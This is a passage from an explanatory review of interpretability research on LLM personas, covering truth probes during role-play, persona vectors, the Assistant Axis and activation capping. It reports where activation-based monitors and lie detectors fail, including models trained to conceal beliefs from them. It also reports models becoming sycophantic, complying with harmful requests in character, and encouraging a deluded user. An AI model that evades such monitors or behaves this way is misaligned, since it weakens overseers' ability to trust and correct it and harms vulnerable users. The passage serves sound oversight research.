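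Tracking relations such as "present speaker" is therefore not enough to tell the Assistant from a character it plays. If the model plays a frightened scholar, the present-speaker vector for fear should become active in an assistant turn, just as it would if the Assistant were frightened. Someone monitoring that vector would need other evidence to know whose fear it was. A developer who suppressed the present-speaker vector for anger to calm the Assistant should also expect the villains in its stories to become less angry.

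## Does the persona change what the model represents as true?

When a model playing the scholar of 1500 writes that the Sun goes round the Earth, we can't tell from the output whether the model still represents the claim as false. The stories about Noor and Anna gave each character's belief, but the model has to supply the scholar's beliefs itself, and they contradict facts it learned in training.

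Researchers investigate this by looking for a *truth direction*, along which activations for true and false statements differ. If the Sun sentence gets the same low reading whether the Assistant or the scholar asserts it, the model would be representing the proposition's truth independently of the speaker, and the scholar's answer would have to come from some other part of the activations. This would be strong evidence of separation, because the two speakers disagree about this proposition. If the reading rises when the scholar speaks, either the role has changed what the model represents as true or the direction measures something besides truth.

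### How to find a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short, uncontroversial statements, such as claims about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement and took the difference between the averages for true and false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

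The probe scores a new statement by multiplying θ by the statement's activation. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified Spanish translations as correct or incorrect with over 95% accuracy.

Such a probe might only detect whether a text is probable, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. With negation, the more probable statement can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country for the 70-billion-parameter model is "France". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probable and improbable text, and these did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability diverge. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how probable a text is.

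Marks and Tegmark then added the direction to the activations of false translations in the 13-billion-parameter model. When the direction was derived from statements about cities and their negations, adding it moved the model 85% of the way to labeling false translations "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. Subtracting it from the activations of true translations moved the model 97% of the way to treating them as false. A direction from logistic regression, another way to train a probe, classified the statements about as accurately but moved the model only 33% and 52% of the way, respectively.

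Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed. The distinction matters for the scholar, since people in 1500 commonly believed that the Sun went round the Earth.

Models may even develop a truth direction because some authors are more reliable than others. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict what came next. This resembles Andreas's toy encyclopedia, where a few statements revealed the author's type. Fine-tuning a model on true answers about some topics can also make it more truthful about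 unrelated ones, as if it had learned to write as a truthful author. If truth directions arise this way, they may partly represent how reliable the author is, and would not be independent of the speaker.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a factuality direction still separates factual from non-factual answers as a conversation develops. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, put "Yes" or "No" in the assistant turn, and trained a probe on the activation of that word to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Supplying both answers let them compare the probe's readings for the true and false answers to the same question.

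In an early test by Lampinen and colleagues, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, their first probe scored false answers higher than true ones. It had probably learned to detect the appropriate answer, which in ordinary chats is nearly always the true one. For the main experiments, they included opposite-day examples in the probe's training, so that it had to find a direction on which true answers scored higher with or without the instruction.

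They then replayed two conversations that other sources had written, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's readings for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. But for questions about the conversation's topic, the readings reversed, and false answers scored higher than true ones.

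The model's answers changed too. This table gives the percentage it answered correctly, which is separate from the probe's readings.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Several controls suggest that the model was adapting to a role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each turn. A story about a conscious language model had a much smaller effect than the conversation about consciousness, so the topic alone cannot explain the reversal. A replayed conversation had much the same effect as one Gemma had taken part in. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its own statements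 about chakras, the readings moved partway back towards the truth.

The reversal also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, which was too inaccurate on the other questions to give a baseline.

The questions about consciousness are less informative than they look because their content depends on who is answering. The "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" is an indexical in Kaplan's sense, so if the conversation has changed the speaker from the Assistant to a conscious machine, "yes" may be the right answer for that character. The same change of speaker could explain why the model became worse at questions about its own identity after calling itself a god. Whether chakras exist doesn't depend on who is answering, so the chakras result is better evidence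 that the reading for a fixed proposition can change.

Lampinen and colleagues took these readings after the model had received the answer, so they could not test whether the direction influenced what the model said. In a separate experiment, they steered along a different direction, which predicted a "yes" before the model answered. Adding the same vector along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely to after the chakras conversation.

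### A scholar whose answers bypass the probe

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) is the most direct test of the Sun example. Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, then asked about falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models said that 41% to 89% of these falsehoods were true, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. Truth probe readings also shifted towards "true".

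The persona's effect on the model's answers seems to depend little on any change in what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, that effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. For example, suppose the persona raises the share of falsehoods the model labels true from 5% to 65%, an increase of 60 percentage points. Reducing that increase by 13% would still leave the share at about 57%.

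Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's outputs correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A monitor using this probe could therefore appear to detect what the model represents as true about the Sun while detecting a signal that mostly accompanies the answer rather than causing it.

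Ghosh's result is compatible with the interventions on LLaMA-2. Marks and Tegmark showed that adding a truth direction can change an answer, while Ghosh's removal experiment suggests that models playing a scholar mostly don't need one to answer. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and considered only linear probes. The models might also represent truth nonlinearly, or in places that the removal missed.

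### Darwin and the aether

The size of the shift in the readings is easier to judge from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them types from particular eras. For each persona, they sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them. Their examples for Charles Darwin include the Sun sentence:

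| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The aether was a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. The top row provides the main comparison, because both kinds of statement are false and only the persona's attitude differs. Let *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) be the truth reading for statement *x* when the model plays persona *p*, and *t*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) the reading without a persona. For a falsehood *A* that the persona accepts and a falsehood *R* that the persona rejects, Sturgeon and colleagues calculated

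$$[t_p(A)-t_0(A)]-[t_p(R)-t_0(R)]$$

This is the interaction used earlier to test additivity. It would be zero if the persona shifted every truth reading equally, or not at all. It was positive for all 15 personas, both when the researchers described the persona in a prompt and when they fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers, so the persona shifts some truth readings more than others.

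But the effect was small. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods the persona would accept by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. Their final scores were 0.43 and 0.36, well below the 0.86 for truths the persona would accept. The models did take on the roles, since the fine-tuned Llama answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time.

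Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model assert a claim in character and then told it that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 14% of the time and its true beliefs 65% of the time. In one example, the model, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it stays in character but withdraws the claim, replying "I confess I am no physicist." Darwin's modesty could explain this reply, but it would not explain why the personas defend their true beliefs so much more often.

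Other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which teaches a model a character's voice and worldview from a written description, produced a shift of 0.124 in Llama. The trained model defended the persona's false beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data such as bad medical advice makes a model broadly harmful. That figure is for falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities, so it can't be compared directly with results for beliefs about the aether. Still, prompted and trained personas may clearly differ in how much they change what a model represents as true.

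Differences in what the researchers measured may partly explain why Llama showed small shifts and Gemma showed complete reversals. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation of a "Yes" or "No" that either fitted or clashed with a long conversation, so their probe may have partly detected whether the answer fitted the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of a full statement, after a much shorter set-up. They put the statement in a user turn but got similar results when they moved it to an assistant turn, so the role probably doesn't explain the difference. Nobody has run both methods on the same model and the same statements.

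### Belief, role-play or a faulty probe

If playing a role replaced the model's beliefs with the persona's, the model should reason from the persona's errors and defend them about as firmly as its true beliefs. But Llama fine-tuned to play historical figures rarely defended the figures' errors, and reasoned consistently from them only about a third of the time. Researchers at Anthropic found that models given false facts only in a prompt abandoned them under pressure, while models fine-tuned on documents containing the false facts held on to them. It is therefore plausible that some kinds of training make a model adopt a persona's beliefs, but ordinary role-play probably doesn't.

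A better account of role-play is that the model works out what the persona would say. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this explanation for the readings that swung with each turn of the argument about consciousness. It also fits Ghosh's finding that the scholar's answers depend mostly on something other than the truth directions. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction that separates the falsehoods a persona accepts from those it rejects, and it is almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). As with emotions, the angle alone is weak evidence, so Ghosh's intervention is the stronger evidence.

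This account works less well for the default Assistant. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested whether a model acts on false beliefs when it learns that "Qwen3" holds them. When the information was in the prompt, the model did not act on the beliefs. After fine-tuning on documents that described them, it acted on harmless beliefs moderately often and on beliefs that would harm the user much less often. If the model were predicting what Qwen3 would do, it should have acted on the beliefs in both settings. Perhaps a model acts on someone's described beliefs only if something also prompts it to play that person.

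The probes may also be measuring how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. A statement about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin better than one about the Sun orbiting the Earth, so its reading could rise even if the model represented both as equally false. Questioning the model won't resolve this. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, so no prompt can ensure that the model answers outside the role it is playing. A user who asks the scholar for an honest opinion about the Sun may still get an answer in character.

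*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) raises a more general objection to truth probes. A probe must misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it FALSE, and if it is false, the probe scores it TRUE. Jansma concludes that no probe can be right about every sentence in a language rich enough to describe the probe. In a toy demonstration on Qwen3.5-4B, a probe correctly classified 94% of ordinary test sentences, but its scores for paradoxical ones were scattered.

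Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only a little. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score ½, because its score *x* must equal 1 − *x*. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back.

Jansma's argument seems to have no published reply, but it has little bearing on the Sun example, because "The Sun goes round the Earth" does not refer to any probe. Jansma also accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. A probe for what a model believes does not have to match the facts, since the model can be mistaken or have no settled view of a paradox.

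*Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), found that lie detectors based on activations became much less accurate on models trained to conceal beliefs that the researchers had verified. The researchers concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

When a model prompted to play the scholar says that the Sun goes round the Earth, it has most likely worked out what the scholar would say. It is much less certain that the model also represents the claim as false. A useful next test would give the same model the Sun sentence while it plays the scholar and again while it plays Darwin, who would reject it. The wording and the facts would be identical, so neither could explain a difference in the truth readings. To check whether the readings merely reflect how well the sentence fits the conversation,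 researchers could have each character quote the other's view without endorsing it. If the direction tracks the speaker's belief, the sentence should still read as false when Darwin quotes the scholar.

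## Directions for traits and for the Assistant

The scholar of 1500 and the Assistant differ in temperament and manner as well as in their beliefs about the Sun. The scholar might be vain, for instance, or quick to flatter a patron. Researchers look for such differences in a model's activations in two main ways. One is to find a direction for a single trait, called a *persona vector*. The other is to compare the Assistant with hundreds of other characters to find the *Assistant Axis*, a direction that runs from those characters towards the Assistant. Both methods average activations over many answers. But the content and wording of the answers also vary with the character, so averaging alone does not separate the speaker from what is said.

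### How to extract a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues devised the first method, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes the materials, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists as five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. For impoliteness, one prompt might tell the model to be harsh and the other to stay respectful. The questions give the trait a chance to appear without naming it. For "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

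The model answers each question under each prompt, and a second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Researchers then discard answers that don't match what the prompt asked for. For example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if the one prompted to show the trait scores at least 50 and the one prompted to avoid it scores below 50.

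The next step is to average the activations over all the tokens of each answer. At layer ℓ, the persona vector for trait *t* is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} \bar{h}_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} \bar{h}_\ell(x)$$

where *D*⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, *D*⁻ is the set that do not, and *h̄* is the average activation over one answer.

This gives a vector for every layer. To choose one, researchers steer the model with each vector while it answers new questions, and pick the vector that raises the judge's score most. The best layer is usually somewhat past the middle, such as layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Where is the Mind?*, steering in the last layers has essentially no effect, likely because the vector influences what sort of answer the model works out, and the model has already worked that out by then.

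### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Anthropic demonstrated the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts, adding the "sycophancy" vector produced flattery, and adding the "hallucination" vector produced made-up information.

Anthropic also tested the vectors with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The "evil" vector was more active just before the model gave an evil answer. The model had not yet written anything, so the content of its answer can't explain this activity, but the content of the system prompt might, since it described the trait.

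Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) later obtained similar results in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, where they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with vectors for the same three traits. Two different judges scored the answers and found similar trends as the steering grew stronger. Zeng and colleagues then tried 53 traits on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy increased most. Traits such as being goal-oriented hardly changed, because the models already showed them strongly without steering.

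Gpt-oss-20b would not write evil answers when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no examples to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model still produced evil behaviour in the original. The method can therefore miss a direction that exists because the model does not produce the examples needed to find it.

Persona vectors seem to pass the readout test reasonably well, since they work on questions that weren't used to extract them. They do less well on the harder tests. After fine-tuning had made a model behave worse, Anthropic subtracted the relevant persona vector, which reversed the change but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By the standard of the swap test, the subtraction removed something that the well-behaved and badly behaved versions should share. Anthropic had more success using the vectors during training.

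Adding two persona vectors also does not always produce both traits at full strength, though it should if traits were independent. Zeng and colleagues added the vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, and the traits in some pairs weakened each other by more than 20 points out of 100. This happened only between traits that the model does not show by default. Part of the weakening may occur because two vectors disturb the activations more than one does.

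Erasing a direction also has only partial effects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines eight models' tendency to give in to the user, a behaviour related to sycophancy. It compares cases within the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. Models below seven billion parameters had no usable direction. In larger models where the direction had an effect, deleting it at every layer removed about a quarter of the behaviour. The study also found a direction that stood out clearly from those obtained with shuffled labels but had no detectable effect on the model's behaviour.

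### A map of 275 characters

A persona has many traits at once, so a list of persona vectors does not show how whole characters relate to one another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from characters instead. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from "editor" and "gamer" to "oracle" and "hive", and write five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work.

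Each model answered all 240 questions under every prompt for a role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted these by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations separately for the "fully" and "partly" groups, so one role could yield two vectors. For the default Assistant, they asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

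They then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In two of the three models, a handful of these directions covered most of the variation. Many more would have been needed if the characters differed in hundreds of unrelated ways.

| Model | Components for 70% of the variation | Roles at one end of the first component | Roles at the other end |
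|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | engineer, analyst | bohemian, bard |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | evaluator, consultant | bohemian, wanderer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | tutor, consultant | ghost, hermit |

The first component ordered the roles almost identically in every model (correlations exceeded 0.92). The default Assistant was near one end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. It was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components, which were also harder to interpret. The second ran from collective beings such as "swarm" to individuals such as "teenager" in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

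Since the first component may not have this meaning in every model, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

$$v_{\text{Assistant}} = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

Here μ<sub>default</sub> is the average activation of the default Assistant and μ<sub>roles</sub> is the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at each model's middle layer. The caution about the first component was needed because the Assistant was not at either end of it in the older Llama 3.1 70B.

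### Steering towards and away from the Assistant

Models often keep their identity as an AI when they take on a professional role. When Qwen3-32B was asked to be an economist and say where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In similar tests on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as "lawyer" and "debugger", this steering made all three models more likely to adopt the role as their identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, while Gemma tended to take on a nonhuman identity. With very strong steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role.

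Steering towards the Assistant made models less willing to play harmful characters assigned by a prompt. They usually still discussed the topic but offered a harmless alternative. Position on the axis therefore causally affects the character a model plays, but it does not determine which character that is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and steering in the same direction made Qwen play people and Gemma play software.

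### The axis before post-training

If the axis records which persona the model is using, and post-training mostly selects a persona that already exists, the axis should be present in some form before post-training. To test this, Lu and colleagues used the axes from two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, to steer the corresponding pretrained models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. The direction apparently already represented something like "helpful professional" before post-training linked it to AI.

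In a second comparison, Lu and colleagues had pretrained Gemma read the chat model's answers rather than play the roles itself. The resulting role vectors were almost identical to the chat model's, with cosine similarities above 0.99. This shows only that the two networks represent the same text in nearly the same way, which would be true whether the vectors captured the speaker, the style or the content.

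*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* avoids this weakness by having pretrained networks write their own text. Since these networks don't reliably follow instructions, the study gives them a description of a character called Alex and has them continue a story about what Alex does. Usable persona vectors appeared in OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they could already steer the finished chat model.

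That result also helps explain what a persona vector represents. The vector for evil came from text about Alex, yet it changed how the chat model behaved. The same direction apparently represents a trait whether it belongs to someone in a story or to the Assistant. A persona vector therefore represents the trait without specifying who has it, much as a single representation of a colour was used for both Anna's belief and reality.

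### Drift in long conversations

A conversation can move a model along the Assistant Axis even when no one asks it to play a role. Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*. They simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas (coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions of AI), with another language model as the user and up to 15 turns per conversation. They averaged the activations over each reply and measured where that average fell on the axis.

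Coding and most writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well away from it. This happened with each of the three language models used to play the user. The messages that moved the models furthest away disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits moved the models toward the Assistant.

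A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message, rather than on the gradual slide that "drift" suggests. A numerical summary of that message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This could happen if the model adapts its persona to each request, but also if the axis partly measures topic, since replies about grief and software differ in content whoever writes them.

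*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions as coding agents, and found that some drifted substantially even while coding, mainly in how they described their identity and in their tone. Compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely did. *ContextEcho* measured behaviour rather than activations, so its results don't directly contradict those of Lu and colleagues, but they suggest that 15 turns is too short a test.

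Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The position of the first reply correlated with the share of requests the model then complied with (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Farther away, compliance depended a lot on the character, and the demon complied more often than the angel.

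The first question was unrelated to the later request, so the topic of the first reply is unlikely to explain this correlation. But the role description stayed in the conversation and could have affected the position and the compliance separately.

### Capping the activation

Steering a model towards the Assistant all the time risks damaging answers that had nothing wrong with them. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the model strays. It replaces an activation *h* with

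$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. The product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position on the axis. If the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor.

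Capping had to cover several layers to be effective. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with the threshold near the Assistant's typical position. When prompts assigned the models harmful characters, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, though a summary by Anthropic gives roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose these settings from many using the same kinds of scores, so the figures probably overstate the benefits slightly.

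Capping also helped in simulated conversations where drift had bad consequences. In one, a user became convinced they were awakening a conscious AI, and Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned their family's concern. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured replies and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

These results come closer to passing the swap test than those for persona vectors, because the intervention changed the speaker and left the model's skills intact. But the test was fairly easy, because the questions on knowledge and mathematics went to the default Assistant. Its position was already near the threshold, so the cap probably had little to change. A more informative test would have a model solve the same problems while playing the ghost or the bard, with and without capping. If the axis carries only the persona,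 capping should stop the bard from rhyming without changing which problems it solves correctly.

### What else differs between the answers

Suppose that the activation for an answer is a sum of three terms: one for the question, one for the speaker (*s*), and one for everything particular to the answer, including its content and wording (*a*). Both sides of a persona vector use the same questions, so the question terms cancel, leaving

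$$v = (s^+ - s^-) + (\bar{a}^+ - \bar{a}^-)$$

where bars denote averages. The first bracket is the difference between the speakers. The second would vanish only if the answers differed in no consistent way, and they plainly do. In the example of the wallet, the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. It differs from a decent answer in the advice it gives and in its tone. With hallucination, the false content *is* the trait. Filtering by the judge's score doesn't help, because it keeps the answers whose content shows the trait most clearly.

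The Assistant Axis has the same weakness. Bards and ghosts speak in a literary manner and consultants do not, so the axis could partly be a scale from poetry to plain prose. Strong steering produces mystical prose, which makes this more plausible. Lu and colleagues examined 18,777 replies from ordinary chats and found that the components of persona space accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. They suggest that the rest is likely to include content and syntax. But most of these replies presumably came from the default Assistant, so if the components represented only the persona, their values should have varied very little.

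Some controls narrow down the possibilities. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compared its vectors with random ones and with vectors from shuffled labels. It also extracted the vector for evil from three kinds of text and tested each vector on all three. The table shows how much each vector raised the scores for evil, which were between 1 and 2 out of 100 without steering.

| Vector taken from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
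|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the one for the vector from dialogue tested on narration. The vector from narration worked even better on dialogue than the vector from dialogue did. The vectors therefore can't be capturing the format of the text. They could still be capturing harmful content, since evil characters do harmful things in every format.

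Danilov and colleagues reduced differences in the questions by building their own axis from 40 neutral prompts that would suit either the Assistant or a character such as Poppy, a talking dog, but the answers could still differ. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the tightest control, which also holds the answer fixed. A model reads the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, so any difference in the activations over the answer must come from the description. The resulting directions overlapped much more with each other across four unrelated subjects (0.51) than with directions for style (0.18) or topic (0.10).

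This is good evidence that a model represents something about the speaker beyond the words it is reading, but it does not show how much of an ordinary persona vector that component makes up. The two descriptions also differ in content, and the representations of later tokens can carry over the idea of recklessness from the earlier text. Since the model wrote the answer under a neutral prompt, the answer may also simply be more surprising from one speaker than from the other.

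Successful steering can't settle the matter either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for small pushes, many different vectors have the same effect. If *J* is the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output, and *w* is a vector for which *Jw* = 0, then

$$J(v + w) = Jv$$

Where such a *w* exists, adding any multiple of it to a persona vector doesn't change the result, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well. But the matrix depends on the prompt, so a *w* that has no effect for one prompt may have one for another. Testing on varied prompts should therefore rule out many of the alternatives. The proof doesn't contradict the finding that persona vectors control traits, but it weakens the claim that a model represents a trait along exactly the direction researchers extracted.

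### The Assistant in 31 languages

Translation is another control, because it changes the wording of a prompt but keeps its meaning. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions.

If each language simply adds a term λ to the activations, that term should cancel when researchers subtract the characters' average, *r*, from the Assistant's, *a*:

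$$(a + \lambda) - (r + \lambda) = a - r$$

The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, with an average of 0.74. Axes from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so if noise were the only difference, the similarity between English and Swahili should be about 0.93. If the effects of language and persona were additive, every language would have the same axis, so these results show that the two interact, mildly for Spanish and strongly for Swahili.

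Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one, and the same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. This may be partly because Qwen is worse at acting in these languages. It took on roles fully in 82% of answers in the best-resourced languages but 38% in the least-resourced. Yoo and colleagues used only the fully acted answers, but even those may be less convincing in the latter languages. They also relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked. With a version of the persona vector method, which contrasted the Assistant with five roles far from it, the average similarity to English was higher, at 0.92 for well-resourced languages and 0.71 for the least-resourced.

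Chinese is an exception to the trend. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, even though a Chinese company developed Qwen and probably trained it on a lot of Chinese text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, since Qwen models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely.

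The differences between languages would also interfere with activation capping. When the threshold was set in English, the default Assistant fell below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter ordinary replies. A constant term for each language could explain that part of the result, because it would shift all of that language's readings equally. Developers could correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each language. They would need a new axis only for languages in which its direction had also changed.

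Even so, the languages have enough in common for the English axis to be useful in other languages. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages while prompting it to play a harmful character. Steering strongly towards the Assistant cut the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When they steered away from the Assistant, the language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than the English one.

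## Changing the persona while holding the task fixed

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both come from answers that differ in content as well as speaker. Malik and ElSherief (2026) took a more direct approach in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*. They gave a model the same mathematics problems with and without a persona, found everything in its activations that distinguished the two cases, and changed only that.

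### Peeling a persona out of the activations

The method, *iterative nullspace projection*, repeats a simple form of erasure:

1. Give the model 350 problems, each once after "You are an assistant" and once after a persona instruction, such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji". Average the activations over each whole prompt.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Its weights form a direction *w*.
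3. Remove the part of every activation that lies along *w*.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until the classifiers do no better than chance.

Most work on persona vectors identifies only one direction, but this process found between 18 and 36 at layer 20, depending on the persona and the model. Together, these directions form the *persona subspace*.

In round *k*, multiplying an activation by this matrix removes the part along *w*:

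$$P^{(k)} = I - \frac{w^{(k)}w^{(k)\top}}{\lVert w^{(k)}\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the matrices from all the rounds gives one projection, *P*<sub>content</sub>, which keeps whatever survived. The other projection, *P*<sub>persona</sub> = *I* − *P*<sub>content</sub>, keeps whatever the rounds removed. The new activation is then

$$\tilde{h} = h\,P_{\text{content}} + \beta\, h\,P_{\text{persona}}$$

Suppose an activation is (4, 2, 5) and the first classifier finds the direction (1, 1, 0). The part of the activation along that direction is (3, 3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 5). If the next classifier finds (0, 0, 1) and a third does no better than chance, the persona part is (3, 3, 5) and the content part is (1, −1, 0). Setting β to 1 gives back the original activation, and setting it to 0 removes the persona part. Setting it to 2 gives (7, 5, 10), and setting it to −1 reverses the persona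 part, giving (−2, −4, −5).

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas this rule changes each activation in proportion to how much of the persona it already contains. In the example, doubling the persona adds (3, 3, 5), but it would add only (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) to an activation with a tenth as much of the persona.

### Emoji, capitals and frustration

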